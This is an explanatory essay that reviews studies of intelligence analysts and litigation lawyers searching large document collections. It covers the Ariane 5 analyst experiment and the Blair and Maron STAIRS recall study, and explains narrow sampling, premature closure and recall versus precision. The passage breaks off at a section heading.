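# How analysts with too many documents search narrowly and stop early, and what helps

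## The task: answering a question from more documents than anyone can read

Several professions answer questions by searching collections of documents that are too large for anyone to read. An intelligence analyst does this when an official asks about a foreign army, and a lawyer does it when a lawsuit depends on what is in a company's files. People who check the work of AI systems increasingly do it too. They search, read some of the results, and answer from those, so their answers depend on which documents they read and when they stopped. Researchers have watched analysts and lawyers do this to find out how little they read and whether they know what they missed.

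Intelligence analysts write assessments for officials who have to make decisions. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) point out in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* that analysts rarely see the events in question. Analysts work mostly from databases of reports by field agents and trade-magazine journalists, and infer from them what most likely happened and what may follow. The reports often disagree, and some are wrong.

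The anthropologist Rob Johnston spent two years among American analysts and collected 489 interviews for *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. One analyst described the routine to him. When a question comes in, the analyst reads what the office has already published on the subject, checks the data, then returns to the question and looks for links to the earlier publications. Once the analyst has a likely answer, colleagues discuss it until they more or less agree, and the written version goes out for review. Johnston saw a risk that analysts who start from the office's last answer will search the new reports for support for it.

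### One day and 42,000 reports

In the late 1990s, an analyst typically received hundreds of emails a day that software had selected by keyword, and sorted many of them into a personal database. Someone who had followed one country this way for years knew most of the material before any question arrived. According to *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), analysts had once been expected to read the vast majority of the reports available to them. Analysts cannot meet that expectation when the question concerns something nobody has been following.

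One analyst told the researchers he had been given 24 hours to report everything he could about the command and control structures in Somalia, meaning who gave orders to whom and by what means. No analyst had been tracking the country. He ran keyword searches in a database at his site and got 42,000 documents. Based on a similar earlier task, he estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages in a day.

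At that speed, scanning all 42,000 documents would take 2.8 days. In the one day he had, he could scan 15,000 of them, or 36%, and would have no time left to write. Scanning 15,000 messages in a day allows a little under six seconds for each if he works around the clock. In a twelve-hour day it allows less than three, enough for a title and perhaps a first line. If he instead read each report properly, at two minutes each, he could cover 720 in 24 hours without sleep, or 1.7% of the hits, and all 42,000 would take 58 days of nonstop reading.

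The story is one man's recollection in an interview, and nobody timed him. But even if he could scan twice as fast as he thought, he would still need 1.4 days. The 42,000 came from one database, and he could also have searched commercial news archives and classified and unclassified websites.

The researchers expected such cases to become more common because the volume of electronic text was growing while the agencies were losing experienced people. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) write in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* that becoming an expert analyst takes about seven years. At the National Air Intelligence Center, an Air Force agency, 30% of the analysts would be eligible to retire within five years. Many of their replacements would be military personnel on three- to four-year postings, who normally spent the first year getting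 a security clearance.

Most of the analysts Johnston interviewed for the Center for the Study of Intelligence named time as one of their greatest constraints. One said that long-term work had taken 60% of the week fifteen years earlier and now took 20 to 25%. A minority, including an analyst on what the trade calls a slow desk, said they had enough time.

### Data overload

Patterson and colleagues define data overload as a condition in which a practitioner, even with tools and coworkers, finds it extremely hard to pick out the small part of a vast field of data that matters and combine it into a coherent assessment.

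This definition doesn't set a number of documents that counts as overload. The same 42,000 reports might not have overloaded someone who had been filing reports on Somalia for ten years. A much smaller collection can overload a newcomer who has only an afternoon, as happened when ten analysts had to explain a rocket failure from about 2,000 reports. Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001) chose the wording in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst* for this reason, and rejected every definition based on the data apart from the person, the task and the tools.

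Others have defined the problem differently, and each definition suggests a remedy. If overload is clutter, the remedy is to show less. If it is a bottleneck, with more reports than hours, the remedy is software that ranks or summarises the reports. Woods and colleagues grant that the second definition describes what analysts feel, and it fits the man with 42,000 hits. But they object to both remedies because a person or program has to decide what matters before the analyst knows what matters. Before 1997, reports mentioning the Zairean opposition figure Laurent Kabila were minor. Then he emerged as the leader of the rebels in the civil war, and old reports about his ties to Uganda and Rwanda became a key to understanding it. A filter that dropped minor figures would have removed those reports. The fall of a town could also mean different things in that war. The fall of Lubutu showed that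 the rebels were pursuing refugees of a rival ethnic group, while the fall of Kisangani showed that they could beat government troops.

The strength of this objection depends on how well software can judge significance in context. It was well founded in 1998, when the available programs ranked text largely by counting words. Later programs might do better, but that has to be tested. However good the software is, a person who receives a reduced set of documents still needs some way to find out what was left out.

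### Where documents drop out

Between the collection and the finished briefing, a document can drop out at each of several stages.

The first is the collection itself, which holds only what somebody reported and somebody else stored. Woods and colleagues describe the databases as opaque to the analyst because new material arrives constantly and nobody indexes most of it. An analyst who searches one database also misses every report that is only in another.

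The analyst types some keywords, perhaps with a range of dates, and the software returns the documents that match. Reports that describe the same event in other words do not appear. If the list is too long, the analyst adds another keyword, which removes more documents, including relevant ones.

The third stage is the set of documents the analyst opens. The results appear as a list of titles and dates on a small screen, which the researchers compare to a keyhole. The analyst has little else to go on when choosing, so an excellent report with a dull title can go unopened.

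The analysts whom Patterson and colleagues observed relied heavily on a few of the documents they opened. These key documents provide the main structure of the answer, and the analyst uses the others to confirm points or fill in details. A document is key because of how the analyst uses it, so it may be a poor one. If it is wrong about the main point, the briefing probably will be too.

The last stage is the briefing. The analyst takes individual statements from the reports, compares them, and builds an account from the ones that seem correct. A statement that would have changed the conclusion can therefore be left out even though the analyst opened the document containing it, because the analyst was thinking about something else at the time or forgot where the statement came from.

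Analysts know much more about the documents they leave out at one end of this sequence than at the other. They know that a report they opened and set aside exists, and they can go back to it. They have at least seen the titles of reports they left unopened in a list. But they see no sign of documents that their query didn't return or that are in a database they never searched.

### Recall and precision

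Two measures from information retrieval research describe how well a search has done. Both require someone to have judged which documents are relevant to the question.

Recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents found

The Somalia search can serve as an example if we invent the unknown figures. Suppose the database held 800 relevant reports and the keywords caught 600 of them among the 42,000 hits. The query then had a recall of 600 ÷ 800, or 75%, and a precision of 600 ÷ 42,000, or 1.4%. Suppose also that the analyst read 720 of the hits, chosen by title, and that 180 of those were relevant. His reading had a precision of 180 ÷ 720, or 25%, much better than the query's, but a recall of 180 ÷ 800, or 22.5%. Losses at successive stages multiply. The query caught 75% of the relevant reports and the analyst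 read 30% of those, so he read 0.75 × 0.30, or 22.5%, of all the relevant reports.

"Found" can mean returned by the query or read by the analyst, and the two give very different results. Any claim about recall needs to specify which definition it uses.

The analyst can work out the precision of his own reading by counting the useful reports among the 720 in front of him. He cannot work out recall, because the 800 relevant reports include some he has never seen. A run of useful documents feels like a successful search, but he may still have missed nearly everything relevant. In the rocket study by Patterson and colleagues, one analyst opened 28 reports, and 24 of them were relevant, a precision of 86%. The investigators estimated that about 60% of the 2,000 reports in the collection, or roughly 1,200, were relevant to the accident, so his recall was about 2%.

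That 2% recall looks worse than it is, because recall counts every relevant document equally and many news reports repeat each other. An analyst trying to explain an explosion does not need to read 1,200 accounts of it. Unlike a lawyer who must hand over every relevant file, the analyst only has to worry about unread documents that contain something new. Low recall makes it more likely that the analyst has missed such a document, but doesn't prove it.

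### Narrow sampling and premature closure

Narrow sampling means reading a small part of a collection, chosen by one query and a few surface cues such as titles and dates. A sample can be small without being narrow. With 42,000 hits and a day to work, any sample will be small, but 720 reports drawn from ten differently worded searches would expose the analyst to a wider range of the collection than 720 from the top of one list.

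Premature closure means ending the search, or settling on an explanation, while evidence that would change the answer is still unread or unnoticed. Physicians use the same term for accepting a diagnosis before ruling out the alternatives.

Searching narrowly and stopping early often occur together, and writers on the subject do not always separate them. Patterson and colleagues, in their list of what a good aid should do, put broadening the search under avoiding premature closure. Patterson, Woods and colleagues, however, name missing a critical cue and closing the analysis too early as separate ways the work can break down. Voshell, Guarino and colleagues (2014) likewise treat premature conclusions as one result of overload, and describe a basic trade-off between narrowing and broadening.

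Narrow sampling and premature closure can each happen without the other. Suppose an analyst has to give the date of a rocket launch. She runs one query, opens the three reports with the plainest titles out of, say, 400, finds the same date in each and stops. Her sampling was narrow, but if the other 397 reports give the same date, she did not close too early, because reading them would not have changed her answer. Now suppose another analyst has two days to read forty reports, and he reads them all. After the fifth he decides that a mechanical fault destroyed the rocket, and he goes through the rest for details that fit. The thirty-first contains a test result that rules the fault out, and he reads past it. His closure was premature even though he read every report.

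The analyst with the Somalia question has to stop at hour 24, when the deadline falls, whether or not he is satisfied. If the unread reports would have changed his briefing, the closure was premature in the sense above, though he made no error of judgement in stopping. He can still control how firmly he states his conclusions and whether he tells the official that he read about 2% of what he found.

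The right remedy depends on which problem the analyst has. More queries would have helped an analyst who read too little, but not the man with forty reports, who needed a reason to doubt his first explanation. Johnston made a related distinction in his work for the Center for the Study of Intelligence. He used "intelligence error" for factual inaccuracies that come from poor or missing data, and "intelligence failure" for an organisation's surprise when its hypotheses were wrong or missing. His terms apply to organisations as well as single analysts, so they fit this distinction only loosely.

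An observer can detect narrow sampling from a log of queries and opened documents. Detecting premature closure requires knowing what the unread or overlooked material contained and whether it would have changed the answer. Nobody knows that in everyday work, so researchers who want to detect premature closure have to build a collection whose contents they already know.

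## Ten analysts and 2,000 reports on a rocket failure

Patterson and colleagues wanted to find out what analysts miss, so they built a collection of about 2,000 news reports on one event, picked out the best reports, and watched ten working intelligence analysts answer a question from the collection. They published the study as a technical report for the US Air Force in 1999 and as a shorter journal article in 2001. The study is small and its numbers do not always agree, but the researchers recorded every query the analysts typed and every document they opened, so a reader can see where in each search the best reports dropped out.

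### The event

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight, number 501, along with four scientific satellites called Cluster. Rockets often fail on their first flight, usually for mechanical reasons, but this one failed because of its software. The engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, a slower rocket, and one of the numbers it computed, the horizontal velocity, grew too large for the space the program reserved for it. The backup guidance unit shut down, and then the main unit did too, for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then received diagnostic data instead of guidance data and swung the engine nozzles over. The rocket veered off course, and the strain triggered its self-destruct system.

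The researchers were new to intelligence work and doubted they could invent a realistic case. Patterson and colleagues later explained that they chose a real accident because they already knew from health care, aviation and nuclear power how accident reporting unfolds. The first stories are dramatic and partly wrong. An official inquiry then publishes its findings, as Ariane's did on 19 July 1996, and the most thorough articles come out in the following weeks. An experienced analyst also told the team that trade magazines such as *Aviation Week and Space Technology* were close to classified reports in style and technical detail.

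### The collection

The researchers and a professional searcher from the agency drew the documents from two commercial databases, LexisNexis and Dialog. The documents dated from 1994 to 1999. About 60% had some information on when or why the accident happened, or what followed. Another 35% gave background, such as accounts of other launch failures. The remaining 5% were irrelevant, including articles about women named Ariane.

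The researchers judged nine documents, fewer than one in 200, to be both on topic and highly informative, and called these high-profit documents. They were the inquiry board's own report and eight articles from the trade and financial press, all published between 19 July and 16 September 1996. Their titles did not set them apart. "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was a high-profit document, while "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" was a one-paragraph abstract with very little in it.

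The researchers picked out several of the nine documents before the sessions and found several more while analysing what the participants did. They thought the collection might hold one or two others at most.

### The analysts and the sessions

Managers at one intelligence agency chose the ten participants, one from each major division, as among their best analysts. The analysts had 7 to 30 years of experience. Some knew about related subjects such as ballistic missiles or communications satellites, but none had been following the Ariane programme.

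The researchers told each analyst in writing that the European Space Agency had lost a satellite in 1996 on the first qualification launch of a new rocket design, and asked for a short briefing on when and why this happened and what the immediate impacts were. They did not name the rocket. They called the question a "quick reaction task", analysts' term for one with a short deadline, and said that the person who wrote it was not available to explain it.

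Before searching, the analysts said what they already knew. Of the eight whose results the researchers used, three knew nothing about the event and two knew only that the new rocket was Ariane 5. Analysts 4 and 7 knew that software was involved. Analyst 8 also knew of the accident but thought it involved propulsion. (The researchers numbered the participants 2 to 11 because number 1 was a trial run.)

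The agency's analysts already had access to the search software, though few used it. The researchers demonstrated only the functions it shared with everyday tools. An analyst could search for keywords, browse a list of titles and dates, open a document, and copy passages into a word processor. A colleague sat by to help with query syntax.

The analysts thought aloud as they worked and read out the number of each document they opened. Two researchers watched every session and prompted anyone who fell silent. They also filmed the sessions and saved the queries, the lists of results and snapshots of the analysts' notes. One researcher used this material to write a step-by-step record of what each analyst read and did, and another checked it against the video.

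The team used these records to identify each analyst's key documents. An analyst might say "Here we go!" when opening one, spend longer on it than on the others, or copy much of it into the notes.

The team left two of the ten out of the results. Analyst 10, who had 30 years of experience, always printed documents to lay them side by side and mark them up. The printer was broken that day, and he did not finish. Analyst 11 tried to explain the loss of a different satellite, SPOT-3, about which the collection had little. Leaving him out was reasonable because his briefing could not be compared with the others. But it also removed the only analyst who misidentified the event, and in real work that mistake would have been worse than any left in the data.

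### Scoring the briefings

At the end, each analyst gave a spoken briefing. Two coders checked it against a list of 20 items, including the date, the cause, several details of the software error, whether the satellites were insured, and how long the failure delayed the next flight. They marked each item as accurate, vague, inaccurate or not mentioned. All 20 items counted equally, although the cause of the accident matters more than the number of seconds before the explosion.

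For eight analysts this made 160 judgements. The coders agreed on 134 (84%) and settled the other 26 by discussion. The journal article by Patterson and colleagues prints this figure as "k = 0.84", which a reader would take for kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The 1999 report shows that it is the plain percentage. If each coder used the four marks about as often as they appear in the final scores, they would have agreed by chance about 39% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.73, which is still respectable. However, the final scores contain only six inaccurate statements, so the coders disagreed on far more items than there were errors. Patterson, who was one of the coders, had also watched every session and knew how each analyst had worked.

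### What the eight analysts did

All eight analysts worked in much the same way. They ran a keyword search, narrowed it until the list of results looked short enough to browse, and stayed with that list. The researchers call this last search the home query. It returned between 22 and 419 documents, and each analyst opened between 4 and 29 of them. Each analyst based the briefing on one to four key documents.

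Analyst 9 took the shortest route to an answer. His first search returned 250 documents, and he narrowed it to 42 and then to 29, which included none of the nine high-profit documents. The first document he opened was about a launch failure in 1994. He sorted the list by date and glanced at an article from November 1997 on the rocket's second flight, which mentioned that software had caused the first one to fail. Then he carefully read a news story from the day after the explosion, when nobody yet knew the cause, and took notes. He decided he had enough to answer and wrongly reported that the rocket's steering system had become erratic and broken off.

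The researchers divided the eight analysts by whether their key documents included any of the nine high-profit ones. In this table, the first four analysts relied on none of the nine, and the last four relied on at least one.

| Analyst | Years of experience | Minutes | Documents in home query | High-profit documents in home query | Documents opened | High-profit documents opened | Inaccurate statements |
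| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 32 | 184 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 | 27 | 194 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 18 | 44 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 73 | 161 | 6 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 68 | 169 | 7 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 | 96 | 419 | 7 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 73 | 66 | 7 | 14 | 5 | 0 |

The analysts who relied on other documents worked for 32 minutes on average and opened 7 documents. Those who relied on a high-profit document averaged 78 minutes and 22 documents. The two groups did not overlap on either measure, though the gap in documents was narrow, with at most 12 opened in the first group and at least 14 in the second. Their average experience was almost the same, at 11 and 10.5 years.

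Analysts in the slow group used their extra time to open more documents. Their total time, including searching and note-taking, came to 3.6 minutes per document opened, compared with 4.5 in the quick group.

The quick group made six inaccurate statements, an average of 1.5 per analyst, and the slow group made none. The quick group's briefings covered 42 of a possible 80 items and the slow group's covered 44, so the quick group did not make more errors by saying more.

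None of the eight analysts stopped because of the deadline, unlike the analyst who had one day for 42,000 documents. The sessions lasted three to four hours, including interviews and a software demonstration, and the longest analysis took 96 minutes. Analyst 9 finished after 44 minutes, with a few hours left.

### Where the good documents went

Eight analysts could each have found nine high-profit documents, for a total of 72 chances. Their home queries returned the document in 43 of those cases, so they missed 29 because of how they worded their queries. They opened the document in only 14 of the 43, so they missed another 29 when choosing from the list of titles. Recall for these nine documents was 60% after the query and 19% after the analysts chose which documents to open.

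The even split combines two different kinds of failure. The home queries of analysts 3 and 9 together returned one of a possible 18 high-profit documents. Both had cut their lists below 30 documents, so they had almost no high-profit documents left to find when they started browsing. The other six analysts had 42 of a possible 54 high-profit documents in their lists and opened 14. Analyst 8 had eight of the nine in his list and opened twelve documents, but none of those eight. A better query could have helped analyst 3 a great deal but analyst 8 very little.

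The analysts still chose better than chance. If Analyst 2 had opened his 29 documents at random from the 161 in his home query, six of which were high-profit, he would have expected to find about 1.1 high-profit documents (29 × 6 ÷ 161). The same calculation for all eight analysts gives a total of about 4.6, but they actually opened 14. Patterson and colleagues did not make this comparison, and it is approximate because some analysts opened a few documents before they reached their home query. But the threefold difference suggests that titles and dates were useful guides, even if weak ones.

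The four analysts in the slow group opened 12 high-profit documents, while random choice would have given about 3.7. The quick group opened 2, while random choice would have given 1, and these numbers are too small to show any skill at choosing.

### Were the better analysts just more persistent?

Patterson and colleagues think the best explanation for the difference is persistence, by which they mean that the analysts who found the good documents took longer and read more. They tested nine other explanations in the 1999 report and found little support for any.

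Five of these concerned skill at searching. The slow group's home queries did not contain a significantly higher share of high-profit documents than the quick group's, or significantly more of the nine. Its members did not agree more closely on search terms, and three out of four in each group used the agency's professional searchers at least occasionally. The one visible difference in tactics was that the quick group narrowed its searches eight times and the slow group twice, though the researchers warned against reading much into so few cases.

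The other four explanations concerned knowledge. The groups had similar years of experience and were equally unfamiliar with the software. The slow group knew slightly more about the accident beforehand, but the difference was not significant. Its members also took somewhat more of their search terms from their own knowledge instead of from the question, but the researchers did not consider this difference important.

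These tests are weak evidence against the alternatives, because a study this small can easily miss real differences. With four people on each side, the test the researchers used can reach the usual 5% threshold only if almost every member of one group ranks above every member of the other. The slow group's home queries returned 27 of 36 high-profit documents (75%), and the quick group's returned 16 (44%). That would be a large difference if it held up in a bigger study, but its p-value was .34, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about a third of the time.

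If the slow group did better only because its members persisted and opened more documents, both groups should have found high-profit documents at about the same rate per document opened. In the table, however, the slow group found 12 in 86 openings (14%), and the quick group found 2 in 28 (7%).

But most of that gap comes from analyst 7, who knew the cause of the accident before he started and built his query on it. Of the 14 documents he opened, 5 were high-profit. Without him, the slow group found 7 in 72 openings, or 10%. That is not much different from the quick group's 7%, which is based on only two high-profit documents. So persistence may be enough to explain the results of analysts 2, 4 and 5, but prior knowledge seems a better explanation for analyst 7's, since he opened only two more documents than analyst 8, who found none of the nine high-profit ones.

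Persistence also describes what the slow group did more than it explains why they did it. The analysts may have kept going because they took the task more seriously. Good documents may also have caused the longer sessions. The high-profit articles were long and detailed, and an analyst who found one early may have seen how much there was to explain and read on.

Analyst 9 provides the best evidence that reading more helps, because we can compare his accounts before and after he read more. After his briefing, the researchers asked him to show what he would do to become more confident. He read further in the same list of 29 documents and found an August 1996 article explaining that the software had been designed for the slower Ariane 4. He then changed his account of the cause from a mechanical failure to a software failure. The list contained no high-profit documents, so an ordinary article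 was enough to correct his most serious mistake. However, the researchers had prompted him to check his work, and he might not have caught the error if he had just read for another hour.

### Did the slow group really make no errors?

The study's most quoted result is that the analysts who relied on the best documents made no inaccurate statements. That result depends on a few coding decisions.

The 1999 report traces the sources of analysts' mistakes and lists some that do not appear in the scores. In a briefing he wrote before speaking, Analyst 7 said the Cluster satellite programme had been cancelled, though the agency later rebuilt all four satellites. This did not count because the coders scored only the spoken briefings. The table shows a zero for both Analyst 5, who misdescribed how the number overflowed, and Analyst 8, in the quick group, who gave the wrong original date for the second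 launch.

Counting those three would raise the slow group's errors from none to two and the other group's from six to seven. The slow group would still have made fewer errors.

The statistical support is also weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Patterson and colleagues give a p-value of .03 for the difference in errors, but with so few people, the probability can be calculated directly. Five of the eight briefings had no coded errors. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight analysts, 5 include only analysts with error-free briefings. So if errors had nothing to do with the documents, a random group of four would be free of errors about 7% of the time. The result is suggestive but does not reach the usual .05 threshold.

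Analyst 8 was an exception. He spent 27 minutes and opened none of the nine high-profit documents, yet he had no coded errors and nine accurate items, more than analysts 2 and 7 had. He may have had no coded errors partly because he attributed his claims to his sources, with phrases such as "it was reported that", which makes a claim harder to mark as wrong. He also left out 11 of the 20 items.

On average, participants who made no inaccurate statements spent more time and read more documents than those who made some, as the summary of the 2001 article says. The five analysts with no coded errors averaged 67 minutes and 20 documents, and the other three averaged 33 minutes and 5 documents. The summary leaves out an exception, analyst 8, who had no coded errors but spent less time than two of the three analysts who did.

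### Numbers that do not match

Two sets of figures in the 2001 article conflict, and the technical report of 1999 has the same conflicts.

One discrepancy concerns analyst 5. According to the text, he opened six high-profit documents and relied on three key documents, all high-profit. In the tables, he opened two high-profit documents, and only one of his three key documents was high-profit. The text must be wrong about the key documents, because one of them was a story from 6 June 1996, headed "False computer command blamed in Ariane V failure", which came out before the inquiry reported. It is not on the list of nine high-profit documents, and the researchers use it elsewhere as an example of a low-profit article.

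The number of high-profit documents he opened is harder to settle, and the tables may give too low a figure. His session record shows that he opened the *Satellite News* article of 5 August, one of the nine high-profit documents. He also opened two articles dated 24 July, when three of the nine appeared. In one of them he noted a prediction that the next flight would be in 1997, which matches the title of one of those three. If both articles were high-profit documents, he opened at least three. If the text is right that he opened six, the analysts opened 18 in total instead of 14, and they missed somewhat fewer such documents when choosing titles than through their queries. He belongs in the slow group either way.

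The other conflict is in the scores for the briefings. In both publications, the slow group averages 11 accurate items and 6.75 left out. But the four analysts' individual scores are 5, 11, 12 and 8 accurate items, which average 9, and 13, 7, 5 and 11 items left out, which also average 9. The printed averages would be right if nine more items had counted as accurate and nine fewer as left out. This suggests that someone changed the individual scores without updating the averages, or mistyped a row, but neither publication contains enough to tell which. The slow group's lead over the quick group, which averaged 7.5 accurate items, is 1.5 items by the individual scores and 3.5 by the printed averages. The conflict doesn't affect the counts of inaccurate statements.

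### How far the results carry

Patterson and colleagues called the study exploratory and warned that its statistics could not confirm anything by themselves. They had run nine tests on a handful of people without controlling for differences between them. They formed the two groups after seeing what each analyst did, rather than randomly assigning analysts to spend more or less time.

The way the researchers formed the groups also makes one comparison circular. Analysts 3, 8 and 9 were in the quick group because they opened none of the nine high-profit documents and so could not have relied on one. The quick group was therefore likely to have opened fewer of the nine. Only analyst 6 opened some of them but relied on other documents. The list of nine may also be biased, because the researchers added to it while studying what the analysts had read, and they were more likely to notice an article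 that several analysts found useful than one that nobody opened.

Only about one in twenty documents in the collection was irrelevant. Patterson and colleagues say that analysts would expect this from searches of their own agency's databases, but not from the web. Almost any query in such a collection returns useful material, so skill at searching may have mattered less than it would in a messier one. The researchers raised this possibility when they found no sign that some analysts had written better queries than others. With so few irrelevant documents, the analysts also kept opening relevant reports, which gave them little reason to suspect that they were missing better ones.

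## Searching: what a query leaves out and why searchers do not notice

Half of the good documents that the rocket analysts missed never appeared in their search results. Patterson and colleagues saved the wording of the queries, which shows how this happened.

### Narrowing until the list looks short enough

When a query returned too many documents, the analysts added a condition to it instead of starting again with different words. The condition could be another keyword, a date range, or a rule that two words must appear close together. Patterson and colleagues call this progressive narrowing.

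Analyst 5 began by searching for the agency named in his question:

esa OR (european AND space AND agency)

The software returned 725 documents. He looked at three articles, learned that the accident happened on 4 June 1996, and limited the list to documents published after 1 June, which left 419. He ran no more keyword searches and opened documents from this list until he finished.

The date limit removed 306 documents, all from before the accident, so it cannot have removed any of the nine high-profit documents, which all described the accident. But his first query had already left out two or three of those nine (the article's figures conflict). The missing documents must have lacked the word "ESA" and at least one of the words "European", "space" and "agency". Adding conditions could not bring them back, because a condition only removes documents. He needed a second query with the rocket's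 name in it, which he knew from the first article he opened.

Analyst 6 made a different mistake. His query was:

1996 AND ariane AND (destr* OR explo*) AND fail*

The asterisk stands for any ending, so a report had to contain a form of "destroy" or "explode" and also a form of "fail". But a journalist who wrote that the rocket exploded had no need to add that it failed.

Patterson and colleagues recommend a faceted query, in which the searcher joins words for the same idea with OR and joins distinct ideas with AND. They would have put his three words in one group and crossed it with a separate idea, such as the payload. With some payload words filled in, that gives:

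1996 AND ariane AND (destr* OR explo* OR fail*) AND (payload OR satellite* OR cluster)

Suppose 80% of the relevant reports contain a form of "destroy" or "explode", 70% contain a form of "fail", and the two occur independently. A query that requires both finds 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the relevant reports. A query that accepts either finds 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 94%. Also requiring the payload group shortens the list, but it drops reports that explain the software and never mention the satellites. The analysts had to say when the accident happened, why, and what followed, so they would have needed several faceted queries.

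Analyst 6's query still returned seven of the nine high-profit documents in this collection, presumably because long articles about the accident used both kinds of word. Analyst 9 copied his words from the question, requiring "1996", "European Space Agency", "satellite", "lost" and "rocket" all at once, and got none of the nine. His query could not match a report that called the rocket a launcher, or said that the satellites were "destroyed".

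Some analysts said aloud that they ought to run new searches for particular facts, but did not. One reason not to was that each new query erased the record of which documents they had opened and marked, along with their window sizes and sort order. Some also said they didn't know what the database held or how their queries related to it.

### What two lawyers found in 40,000 documents

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much people found when they could search as often as they liked. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled to defend itself in a lawsuit. The searchers used STAIRS, a commercial IBM program that looked for words and combinations of words in the text. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified the case as San Francisco's $237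 million suit over delays and cost overruns on the Bay Area's rail system.

The two lawyers who led the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and the search program, turned the requests into queries and sent the lawyers copies of what they found. The lawyers marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and asked for more searching if the set was not good enough. Every search took more than one query, and many went through ten or more revisions.

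The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he was satisfied. Blair and Maron then measured recall and precision for 40 of the requests, and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias in the lawyers' judgements.

Average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Recall was below 20% for 29 of the 40 requests, and it reached the required 75% for only one.

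The lawyers had asked for every vital document, but *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) put average recall for those at 48%. That average excludes 13 requests for which nobody found any vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one vital document that everyone missed, the average would fall to 33%.

Blair and Maron also tested whether the lawyers would search better than the paralegals. They picked five finished requests at random and had the lawyer search for the same information himself, deciding when to stop. The lawyer's recall averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegal. He did better on three requests and worse on two, and the difference was not statistically significant. Five requests were too few to detect a modest advantage, so the lawyers may have been somewhat better searchers. But the lawyer's best result was 26.4%, about a third of the recall he required,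 on a request whose documents he had already judged.

### Estimating what nobody had found

To calculate recall, the researchers needed to know how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed. They could not read all 40,000 documents, and a random sample would have been little help. Most requests had 100 to 200 relevant documents, so a sample of 400 would contain one or two. When they drew a random sample as a check, it contained no relevant documents that the lawyers had missed.

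The researchers looked for missed documents in the parts of the collection closest to the lawyers' own queries. If a lawyer was satisfied with the results for "accident AND valve AND Oakland", they could take the documents that contained "accident" and "valve" but not "Oakland", those that contained "accident" and "Oakland" but not "valve", and so on. Three words give six such sets, and n words give 2ⁿ − 2. The sets do not overlap and contain nothing that the original query returned. The researchers widened some of them with synonyms, drew random samples, and mixed the samples in with the lawyers' ordinary work, so that the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from.

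This method overstates recall because it counts only the missed documents that lie in the chosen sets. Suppose a lawyer found 30 relevant documents and, based on the samples, an estimated 120 more lay in the sets. Estimated recall would be 30 ÷ 150, or 20%. If another 50 lay elsewhere in the collection, true recall would be 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Blair and Maron therefore treat their figures as maximums. Sampling error could still have made the figure for a single request too low, but the uncounted documents bias all 40 figures upward.

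### Why the words did not match

The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with some names. Many relevant documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and often named nobody. People who criticised what had happened tended to write "accident", while those who might be to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting opened by remarking that everyone knew why they were there.

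Technical terms were no more reliable. When the researchers searched for documents on "trap correction", they found that some writers called it "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". The inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and the people who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names before they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more words and phrases that led to further relevant documents.

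A single term could return more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals added others with AND, and queries with four or five terms were common. If each of five words appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and the words occur independently, a query that requires all five returns 0.7⁵, or 17%, of those documents. Blair and Maron's own calculation gives less than 3%, because they also multiply by the chance that the searcher thinks of each word. That is too pessimistic, since a searcher who doesn't think of one word will usually try another. Words about the same subject also tend to occur together, so the real loss is smaller than either figure implies.

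Incomplete text may have lowered recall further. According to Blair, the database generally held only selected portions of each document, about 100,000 pages of text for 350,000 pages on paper. A search could therefore have missed a document because the searcher's word appeared only on a page that nobody had typed in.

### Why the lawyers thought they had enough

The lawyers could see the precision of their searches but not the recall. In eight of the 40 requests, every document the lawyer received was relevant, but average recall for those eight was 10%, and for one it was 2.8%. A lawyer who finds every document relevant has no reason to suspect that most of the relevant ones are still in the files.

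The evidence is mixed for the obvious explanation, that the lawyers mistook precision for recall. If they had, they would have stopped whenever more than 75% of the first results were relevant. But Blair found that they sometimes asked for more searching even when every document in the first set was relevant. On other requests, precision fell sharply as the search went on, and the lawyer still ended up satisfied. Precision averaged 85% for the requests they accepted without revision, not significantly higher than the overall 79%.

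Blair relies more on what the information scientist Don Swanson in 1960 called the fallacy of abundance. On a large subject, almost any reasonable search finds something useful, and finding so much "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". The lawyers sometimes remembered more relevant documents than they had found and kept searching, but they always finished believing they had found 75% of the relevant documents.

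The two lawyers and two paralegals missed relevant documents even though they knew the files well. They had chosen the documents for the database themselves, over about a year. They could recognise a relevant document when they saw it, and judged the same documents almost identically months apart. But they remembered the gist of what they had read, not its wording, and STAIRS searched by wording.

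The test may have exaggerated the lawyers' overconfidence. The lawsuit had settled before the study began, so they were signing off on a defence they no longer had to present, while judging hundreds of documents a day on top of their other cases. They might have searched harder before a real trial. Nobody asked them to estimate recall as a percentage for each request, so the gap between 75% and 20% compares the recall they required with the recall they achieved. Even so, they were astonished when they learned the figures.

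### Salton's objections

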